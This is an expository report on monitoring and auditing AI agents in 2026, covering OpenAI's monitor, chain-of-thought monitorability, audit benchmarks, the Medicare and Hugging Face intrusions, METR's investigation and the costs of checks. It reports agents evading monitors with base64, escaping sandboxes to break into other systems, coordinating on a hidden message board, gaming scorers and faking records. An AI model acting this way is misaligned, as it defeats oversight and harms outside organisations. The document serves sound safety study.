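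When a reviewer confirms a disclosure, the company corrects what it can, for instance by telling the customer whose data leaked and asking the recipient to delete the email. It then changes the work process. It might give the automated reviewer a new rule, run the agent on the same question again to check that the rule works, and keep the question as a test for later versions. If the company doesn't change the process, the monitor will keep finding the same fault every month.

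### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a system of this kind on the coding agents its employees use. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes the system. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the tool calls and the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts.

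The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which OpenAI was working to include. An agent in an unusual set-up may also have unusual access, so the unmonitored 0.1% could matter out of proportion to its size.

OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is fast for an audit but too slow to prevent an upload, which takes seconds. The reviewers then needed more time to read each case and decide what to do.

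The monitor found agents that had encoded commands in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, to get past monitoring. Others had called different versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to plant hostile instructions in messages to their users. OpenAI had not detected any real case of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). It attributed the misbehaviour to agents working around restrictions too readily in order to finish the user's task.

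Even when a case is confirmed, the trace may not show why the agent acted as it did. After hundreds of requests for the time, one agent began replying with instructions to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this was closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attack, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

Critics also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor copies of itself, since a scheming model might not report them. OpenAI's researchers replied that several monitors, including older models, check each trace. Using several monitors gives some protection against a fault specific to one model, but less against blind spots that the company's models share.

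OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, plus others that they hadn't. This is weak evidence about what it misses, because employees report what they happen to notice, and those cases are probably the easy ones. Having people read a random sample of unflagged traces would be better, but it takes a lot of reading. If they read 1,000 and find no serious failure, the rate of serious failures among unflagged traces could still be as high as about 0.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test in which the monitor raised serious flags on 0.063% of tasks for one model and 0.135% for another. A clean sample of 1,000 would therefore not rule out that a monitor misses more serious failures than it catches.

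By September, OpenAI had extended monitoring to every use of its new model Astra with tools, including training runs, evaluations and work for outside customers. It tracked 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6, and its internal system alerted people who could stop the work. A model had to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use it. OpenAI says its internal experience with Astra shaped the monitoring for customers. But it introduced some of the stricter controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so it is hard to tell how much the findings from March contributed.

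### Faults that no single trace shows

The system card's test covered 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

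In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge the fixes. Astra gave the helper every permission available in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. From that trace alone, a reviewer could correct the helper and write a rule against agents that switch off approvals. She couldn't tell whether Astra was safer than Sol, and even 1,000 tasks from each model would be too few, because she could expect about 0.6 serious flags for Astra and 1.3 for Sol.

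An overall rate can also hide a change in the opposite direction. Astra's total fell, but it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and keys. A company that tracked only the total would conclude that it could relax its controls, including those on passwords.

Drift is a gradual change in how an agent performs. Suppose the share of customer emails with a mistake rises from 1% to 2%. A team leader who reads 30 traces a month would then have a 55% chance of finding no mistakes that month. A count of mistakes across all 50,000 emails would rise from 500 to 1,000, but harder questions from customers could cause the same increase. To rule that out, the company can run the current agent on a fixed set of old questions, much as OpenAI kept the earlier conversations fixed.

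To find unfairness, the company has to compare how the agent treats different people in the same situation. In one test, Guan and colleagues have a model give advice on topics such as personal finance or fitness. They run the same scenarios with and without a detail such as the user's gender in the model's stored memory, and measure whether the advice changes.

The customer-service company could do this with requests for more time to pay. Suppose the agent offers a payment plan to 40% of the women who ask. When the company changes only the gender in the same cases, the agent offers a plan to 55%. The effect of gender is

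$$0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15.$$

So at least 15 of every 100 women would have received an offer if they had been men. The comparison doesn't identify these women, but it gives the company a reason to change the agent and reopen all the refusals.

### Auditing before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditors at three stages. Before a run, the auditor gets only the agent's task and list of tools, and has to find tools the task doesn't need. During the run, it gets the trace so far and has to predict whether the run will fail. Afterwards, it gets the whole trace, and one of its jobs is to name the step where the decisive mistake occurred.

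| Stage and test material | Measure | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 1,187 agent configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During: 376 coding runs (SWE-Gym) | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During: 660 customer-service runs (tau-bench) | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After: 126 failed runs (Who&When) | Mistake named first | 0.119 | 0.452 |

F1 combines the share of flagged tools that are unnecessary with the share of unnecessary tools that the auditor flags. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The last measure is the share of failed runs in which the method's first choice is the decisive step.

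The table can't show at which stage auditors work best, because the stages use different material, labels and measures. The 0.452 in the last row is almost four times what random guessing would achieve, while the higher score above it, 0.645, is not far from what a coin toss would achieve.

How the researchers assembled the test material also affects the scores. In one of the six sources for the first stage, the needed tool always came first in the list. A rule that flagged every tool except the first got a perfect score on that source without using the tools' names or permissions. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, and found that a simple rule could detect one kind perfectly from a trace left by the editing. They did not count any of their results on planted faults as evidence. A company that plants errors to test its own reviewers should take the same care, or the reviewers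 may learn only to recognise planted errors.

Zhao and colleagues tested early warning by giving methods the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each trace. The results don't show that links between steps help to predict failure early. With the first quarter of each coding trace, a method that used the links as well as the run's size scored 0.742, compared with 0.629 for a simple model based on size and event counts. But a more flexible model that used only the run's size scored 0.794, and adding the links changed that score by 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020.

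The early prediction is less useful than it looks because failed coding runs tend to be shorter. A quarter of a short run is also short, so the length of the excerpt shows how long the whole run was and helps predict whether it failed. This clue isn't available when monitoring a live agent, because the excerpt could be a quarter of the run or nearly all of it.

In the customer-service runs, size carried little information, and no method reached 0.70, the bar the researchers had set for a useful warning, even with the complete trace. For the two best methods with the complete trace, however, the data can't rule out a true value of 0.70.

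Only this test shows the effect of adding evidence, because the runs, labels, measure and methods stay the same while the trace grows. For the coding runs, the score of the method that used links rose from 0.742 with a quarter of the trace to 0.804 with all of it. The customer-service result suggests that waiting until the end of a run would not be enough to fix a poor early warning. These methods use the size and structure of a trace, so a model that also read the conversation might do better.

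Reading the text of the runs helped find the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5, the best language model on the leaderboard, identified the right step in 57 of the 126 failed runs (45.2%), compared with 21.1% for the best method based on structure. The next three models scored too close to GPT-5.5 to rank. The test cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence. In separate tests not included on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%, so these newer models still missed about half the mistakes.

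Every run in this test had failed, so the models had to find the mistake but not work out whether there was one. The privacy officer would be in the same position after a complaint, and could treat a model's answer as a lead, like the hidden signals in text.

### How far monitoring depends on readable reasoning

OpenAI's monitor receives the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions, and there is good evidence that this helps. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is doing harm. The chain of thought doesn't have to fully explain how the model works, as long as the monitor can extract the relevant information from it. For example, monitorability is low if the reasoning is in French and the monitor can't read French, even if the reasoning is honest.

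In one comparison, monitors that received only the chain of thought did much better than those that received only the actions and final answers, and monitors that received everything generally did best. One of its tests gave agents coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were considering a trick, while others cheated without mentioning it and told the user they had fixed the problem.

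An auditor can ask the agent questions after it has finished. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy", improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller if the monitor received only the model's answer, without its new reasoning. An auditor can save these questions for suspicious cases, but only if the company has kept the original conversation and reasoning and can still run the same model.

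All the monitors in these experiments were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than they are. The results also came from models that have since been replaced. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that monitorability had decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests that included this instruction. OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall.

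The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed, though it remained in a few tests. Astra also has more control over what it writes. When the testers asked it not to think about a trivia question in its chain of thought, it described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the correct answer. A monitor that received only that chain of thought would have had no evidence of how Astra reached the answer.

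The decline also makes it harder to compare the 34 serious flags with the 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that test by judging the chain of thought, so less revealing reasoning could have lowered Astra's count even if its behaviour was no better. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better when OpenAI counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. In simulated office work without the usual confirmation policy, OpenAI found such outcomes in 3.4% of cases for Astra and 18.8% for Sol.

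Less readable reasoning matters more for some faults than for others. A monitor can detect a deleted database or a stranger's address in an email from the actions alone. OpenAI found that a monitor could usually detect highly destructive actions without the chain of thought, and that Astra was easier to monitor from its actions than Sol. But an agent that deliberately does poor work can take the same actions as one that makes an honest mistake. The privacy officer could establish the disclosure from the actions, but the agent's reasoning might be her only evidence of why it opened the second record.

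Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal data through the same layers repeatedly, in Astra. They worried less about monitoring Astra than about competitors taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but this doesn't address the concern about future models.

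### Dividing audit work between people and AI

If a model scans every trace and people review only what it flags, the model largely determines what they see. *CatchBench* suggests that a model's warnings and diagnoses are too unreliable to go unchecked. An experiment with human auditors shows that it can be hard to get people to do this checking.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied people who probed a shopping assistant for failures. These auditors tried to provoke failures, while auditors who reconstruct an incident read about past ones. Both have to search, judge what they find and report it. One AI agent suggested ways to test the assistant, a second flagged possible failures in its responses, and a third drafted the report. The auditors chose what to test and had the final say on what counted as a failure and what went into the report. A fourth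 agent combined the reports for the staff responsible for the assistant.

The 71 auditors worked both with and without this help. With it, their average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next. Park and colleagues also found that auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

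As with permission prompts, frequent acceptance doesn't show how many of the drafts were wrong. AI help seems safest when searching for suspicious traces, because a bad suggestion there mostly wastes time, whereas one made when judging a case can become the official finding. The privacy officer could let a model pick out suspicious traces, then write down her own view of each case before opening the model's assessment. Park and colleagues did not test this procedure, which follows the same idea as asking a code reviewer to predict which cases should fail.

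In interviews, four people whose job is to act on such audits said they needed more than a summary of failures. They needed to know what the audit had covered, because a short list of failures can mean either a good system or a narrow search. They wanted the exact sequence of messages behind each successful attack, so they could repeat it after a repair. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that someone has to maintain and evaluate. If a company updates its monitor and the number of flags falls, it should run the old and new versions on the same traces before concluding that its agents have improved.

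## How late were the agent incidents of 2026 discovered?

The company in the email case learned of its mistake the next morning, when a customer complained. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Nobody noticed until OpenAI searched through old runs almost eight weeks later.

The discovery delay is the time between a harmful action and when the responsible organisation learns of it. News reports more often give the time until publication, which can be much longer because an organisation may know about an incident for weeks before it tells the people affected or the public. Of the two, only the discovery delay measures how well the organisation's monitoring works.

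| Systems affected, and whose agent | Action | First discovered by | Responsible company learned | Those affected got notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
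| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Not established | By 30 July | Not established | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not established | By September | Not established | September |
| An outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | Not established | By 25 September |

The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Most of the Hugging Face dates are from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

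The published dates give only a range for how late Anthropic and Google discovered their incidents. Anthropic had mistakenly given its model internet access during security tests, as Braddish reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. Anthropic could have discovered that first case within a day or after more than three months. Google's test was in May, and The Indian Express reported it in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. At least three months passed before publication, but that doesn't establish when Google knew. Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to Information Age.

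An average calculated from this table would be misleading. Only two of the discovery delays are known closely, and both are OpenAI's. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, which may have the longest delays.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, which was still 18 June in UTC. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal holds aggregated data and no individual medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

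OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it began partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the one in Australia. The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why.

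OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation first so that it could give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency's staff could still confirm the weakness in the portal on 15 September. For the month or so that OpenAI knew about it and the government didn't, anyone else who found it could have used it.

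The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government told the public on 24 September. Counted in Australian dates, the time from the action to publication was

$$54 + 29 + 14 = 97 \text{ days},$$

for discovery, notice and publication in turn. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days. The other 43 came after OpenAI already knew.

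### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. The agents got out of their isolated environment and, from 11 July, into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

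Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July blaming an autonomous AI agent, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

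On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody yet had a reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but had not identified the model behind them. The two companies identified the model only by comparing their records.

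OpenAI therefore learned of the intrusion nine days after it began and a week after it had ended. But OpenAI's staff had come across related activity well before that:

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Similar activity continued in June |
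| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a service that the agents shared | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed security tests on 7 July |

Agents that were meant to work separately left each other notes on the message board. At least one team had seen the board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or how much it mattered. The same problem can therefore have an early and a late discovery date, depending on whose knowledge counts. The later date is usually more informative, because an employee's observation prevents nothing until it reaches somebody with the authority to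 act on it.

OpenAI's tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Staff traced the cause correctly but let the run continue, so the delay was not simply a failure to detect the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them.

Monitoring coverage was also a problem. The monitor that read almost all the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents could have detected this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI had focused such monitoring on coding rather than research runs. OpenAI also had an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, but did not use the reviewer in the test. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried.

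OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what had happened, so the claim is a poor guide to how well the monitoring would detect new kinds of behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, and the on-call staff had not stopped it in the two weeks they had.

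### What an outside investigation could reconstruct

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, arrived at OpenAI on 29 July for a planned two-day visit. They spent six days there because OpenAI invited them back twice to work with more data.

The additional data changed the investigators' findings. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators had first thought that a label in the messages referred to a phase of some project, but they learned from the fuller data that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. An investigator who receives only the traces a company considers relevant may be unable to notice such a mistake.

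METR also tested whether its data was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the data included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and a bit over 90% of all agent activity on the board, since many transcripts had gaps. Any auditor with two overlapping sets of records could run the same check with little effort.

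From these records, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

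OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, whereas METR's explanation is that they were trying to deceive the scorer. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI could guard the answers better if agents are after them, but that would do little about agents trying to deceive the scorer. METR's explanation has better support because it rests on the agents' written reasoning and on how they divided up the work, although METR had to rely on AI systems to read most of this material.

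The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time, around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls with faked records. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. A company that relies on traces for its audits should find out which of its logs an agent can alter.

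The investigators were also limited by the volume of text. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit. These copies wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that took time to find, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice Sol lying but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

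METR can't explain why OpenAI discovered the intrusion so late, because that question was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The most detailed account of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own. It is fairly candid and includes the advice not to stop the run on 27 June, but nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

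OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgment calls in the drafting. Critics of the arrangement wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as transport accident investigators. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work.

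### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI was much quicker in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At most five days passed between the agent's action and publication, compared with 97 for the Medicare portal. The case shows that a company can act within days when it is watching the run, but one case doesn't prove that the new controls work, especially since OpenAI was by then looking for this kind of behaviour.

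Several of the changes in this response bring after-the-fact monitoring closer to the work. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already discussed monitoring sequences of actions as well as individual actions. In August, OpenAI described extending its monitoring of reasoning, tool calls and action sequences across training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June, because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a run.

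Even if everyone keeps to these times, up to an hour can pass. On 11 July, Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first data leaked, but the agents couldn't run commands on Hugging Face's servers until about eleven hours later. A pause after an hour would have been too late to stop the first leak but early enough to prevent most of the rest.

Anthropic halted its external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A pause removes the risk only while it lasts, so the requirements Anthropic set before restarting matter more.

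*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, concerns that kind of requirement. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company requires one before training continues, the people who want to proceed have to justify doing so. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service and resumed testing within two days, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July. A safety case might have slowed the decision to resume. But the agents then found a weakness that nobody had known about, so a safety case would have prevented the intrusion only if it had also covered what would happen if the repaired service failed.

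The most ambitious change would embed independent evaluators in AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whether or not other laboratories did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this commitment.

| Change | Latest established status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | In use in August, and by September on every use of its model Astra with tools |
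| OpenAI's rule to pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Announced in August |
| Automatic shutdown of tests if nobody answers an alert | Under development in August |
| Anthropic's halt to external tests and pause in riskier training | Carried out by 31 August, as a temporary measure |
| Safety cases before OpenAI continues training | Set out in September |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Pledged in September |

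Evidence up to December 2026 supports counting only OpenAI's wider monitoring and Anthropic's pauses as carried out. OpenAI's decision to stop the run in September is consistent with the 30-minute rule but doesn't show how quickly staff acted. The other entries are plans or pledges, which a company can make without changing how it works.

Embedded evaluators could reduce discovery delays the most, because they would already be on site when the first warning came. METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. An evaluator who had received the alert of 27 June could have asked why the run was continuing, and perhaps told the team that had seen the message board in May. Whether evaluators could do this depends on terms the pledges leave open, especially whether they receive the alerts and may publish their findings without the company's permission. After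 six days on site, METR's investigators felt some pressure to protect a working relationship, and evaluators based there permanently would probably feel more.

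## When should an action be checked before, and when after?

A company choosing between checking an action beforehand and auditing it afterwards has to consider how much harm the action could do, how quickly a mistake would be found, how easily it could be undone, how often each check would catch it, and what the checks cost. Finding a mistake after eight weeks may do no harm if it is still easy to undo, but even a minute may be too late if it isn't.

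### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has probability $p$ of causing $H$ dollars of harm. If nobody checks, the company loses $pH$ dollars per action on average.

A prior check costs $c$ per action and stops a share $g$ of the harmful ones. The company pays for the check every time and still suffers the harm from the actions that get through, so its expected cost is

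$$c + p(1-g)H.$$

A later audit costs $k$ per action and catches a share $a$ of the harmful ones. By then the harm has begun, and the company can reverse only a share $r$ of it. The audit therefore saves $ar$ of the expected harm, and the expected cost is

$$k + p(1-ar)H.$$

The prior check is better when its expected cost is lower, which after rearranging gives

$$pH(g-ar) > c-k.$$

The left side is the extra harm that the prior check avoids, and the right side is the extra money it costs. When the harm is large and the checks are cheap, the comparison depends on whether $g$ is larger than $ar$. If people can reverse only 30% of the harm, even a perfect audit reduces harm no more than a prior check that catches 30% of harmful actions.

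In this example, an agent runs commands on a company's database, and one command in 1,000 causes $50,000 of harm. The catch rates of 13.6% for a person and 89% for a classifier come from Anthropic's test with planted commands. The other values are invented, including an 80% catch rate for an audit.

| Check | Cost of the check | Expected harm that remains | Total per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
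| Person, before | $0.50 | $43.20 | $43.70 |
| Classifier, before | $0.01 | $5.50 | $5.51 |
| Audit, 90% of harm reversible | $0.20 | $14.00 | $14.20 |
| Audit, no harm reversible | $0.20 | $50.00 | $50.20 |

The person's approval is worth having, since it saves $6.80 and costs 50 cents. It is better than the audit only if less than about 16% of the harm is reversible. The common recommendation to have a person approve every irreversible action is therefore better than an audit in this example, but a company that did nothing else would still face most of the risk, an expected loss of $43.20 per command.

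The classifier's advantage depends heavily on its catch rate. In Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 19% of unauthorised actions. At that rate, the classifier's total rises from $5.51 to $40.51, and the audit of reversible harm becomes a much better choice. A company should therefore measure the catch rate on its own kind of work before relying on a calculation like this.

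By the same arithmetic, some prior checks aren't worth making. If the harm were $200 instead of $50,000, the expected loss would be 20 cents per command. A 50-cent approval would then cost more than it could save, even if the person never missed anything, but the one-cent classifier would still pay for itself.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

The rule treats a reviewer's catch rate as fixed. In Anthropic's test, the rate fell from 17% to 5% over long sessions, which would cut the saving from a prompt for the database command from $8.50 to $2.50. If fatigue explains the fall, each trivial prompt not only takes time but also makes reviewers less likely to catch problems in later prompts. An attacker could exploit this. HackerNoon describes a threat, listed by the security organisation OWASP, in which someone floods reviewers with low-risk requests and then hides a dangerous one among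 them.

The rule also ignores the cost of false alarms. If each wrongly blocked action wastes $5 of someone's time, the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary tool calls adds 2 cents per action. The 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests would add about $1.60.

Harm can spread before an audit begins. Suppose people can reverse 90% of it on the first day, and that this share halves every day. Auditing the database command immediately gives a total of $14.20, compared with $32.20 the next day and $49.92 after a week. If discovery took several weeks, as it sometimes did in 2026, people could reverse almost none of the harm.

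On the other hand, the rule undervalues audits because it counts only the harm from the action under review. An audit of irreversible harm therefore has no value in the table. But if the audit uncovers a fault that causes one in ten of the failures, the company can pay once to repair it and save $5 on every later command.

### Using both

A company can also check beforehand and audit afterwards. Let $a'$ be the share of harmful actions that the audit catches among those the prior check missed. The expected cost is then

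$$c + k + p(1-g)(1-a'r)H,$$

and the audit is worth adding when $p(1-g)a'rH$ is greater than $k$.

In the database example with 90% of the harm reversible, the classifier and the audit together come to $1.75 per command if the audit catches 80% of what the classifier missed. It would probably catch fewer, because two checks often miss the same actions, as people and the classifier did in Anthropic's test. If the audit's catch rate on those misses fell as steeply as people's did, to about 30%, the total would be about $4.20, still less than the $5.51 for the classifier alone. The audit saves more than it costs here as long as it catches more than about 4% of the classifier's misses.

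A prior check can also improve the later audit by keeping records. Suppose a gate's log raises the audit's catch rate from 50% to 80%, and 90% of the harm is reversible. The better log then saves $13.50 per command, even if the gate never blocks anything. This supports placing a cheap automated check before an action even when oversight relies mainly on the audit.

### What human review costs

The 50 cents in the example buys one minute from an employee who costs $30 an hour. The number of minutes is a bigger problem than the price. HackerNoon cites an estimate that 50 agents making 20 tool calls an hour would produce 1,000 actions an hour that might need approval, and that reviewing a tenth of them would occupy more than three full-time employees. That allows roughly two minutes for each action reviewed.

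When work grows faster than the number of reviewers, a company can hire more of them, let the work wait, or review less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that did some of each. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

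| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a human comment still rose roughly 1.7-fold. The number without one roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment doubled.

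The company limited the effort spent on each review and may have accepted a lower catch rate as a result. The study can't confirm this, because a reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read carefully, and nobody planted errors to test whether reviewers would find them. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to a revert.

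Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spent 20% more time reading. The company is also unusual in having no limits on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

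A company can reduce the load by sending people only the doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for deciding how many cases that should be. In their framework, READY, the cost per case is

$$m + qw,$$

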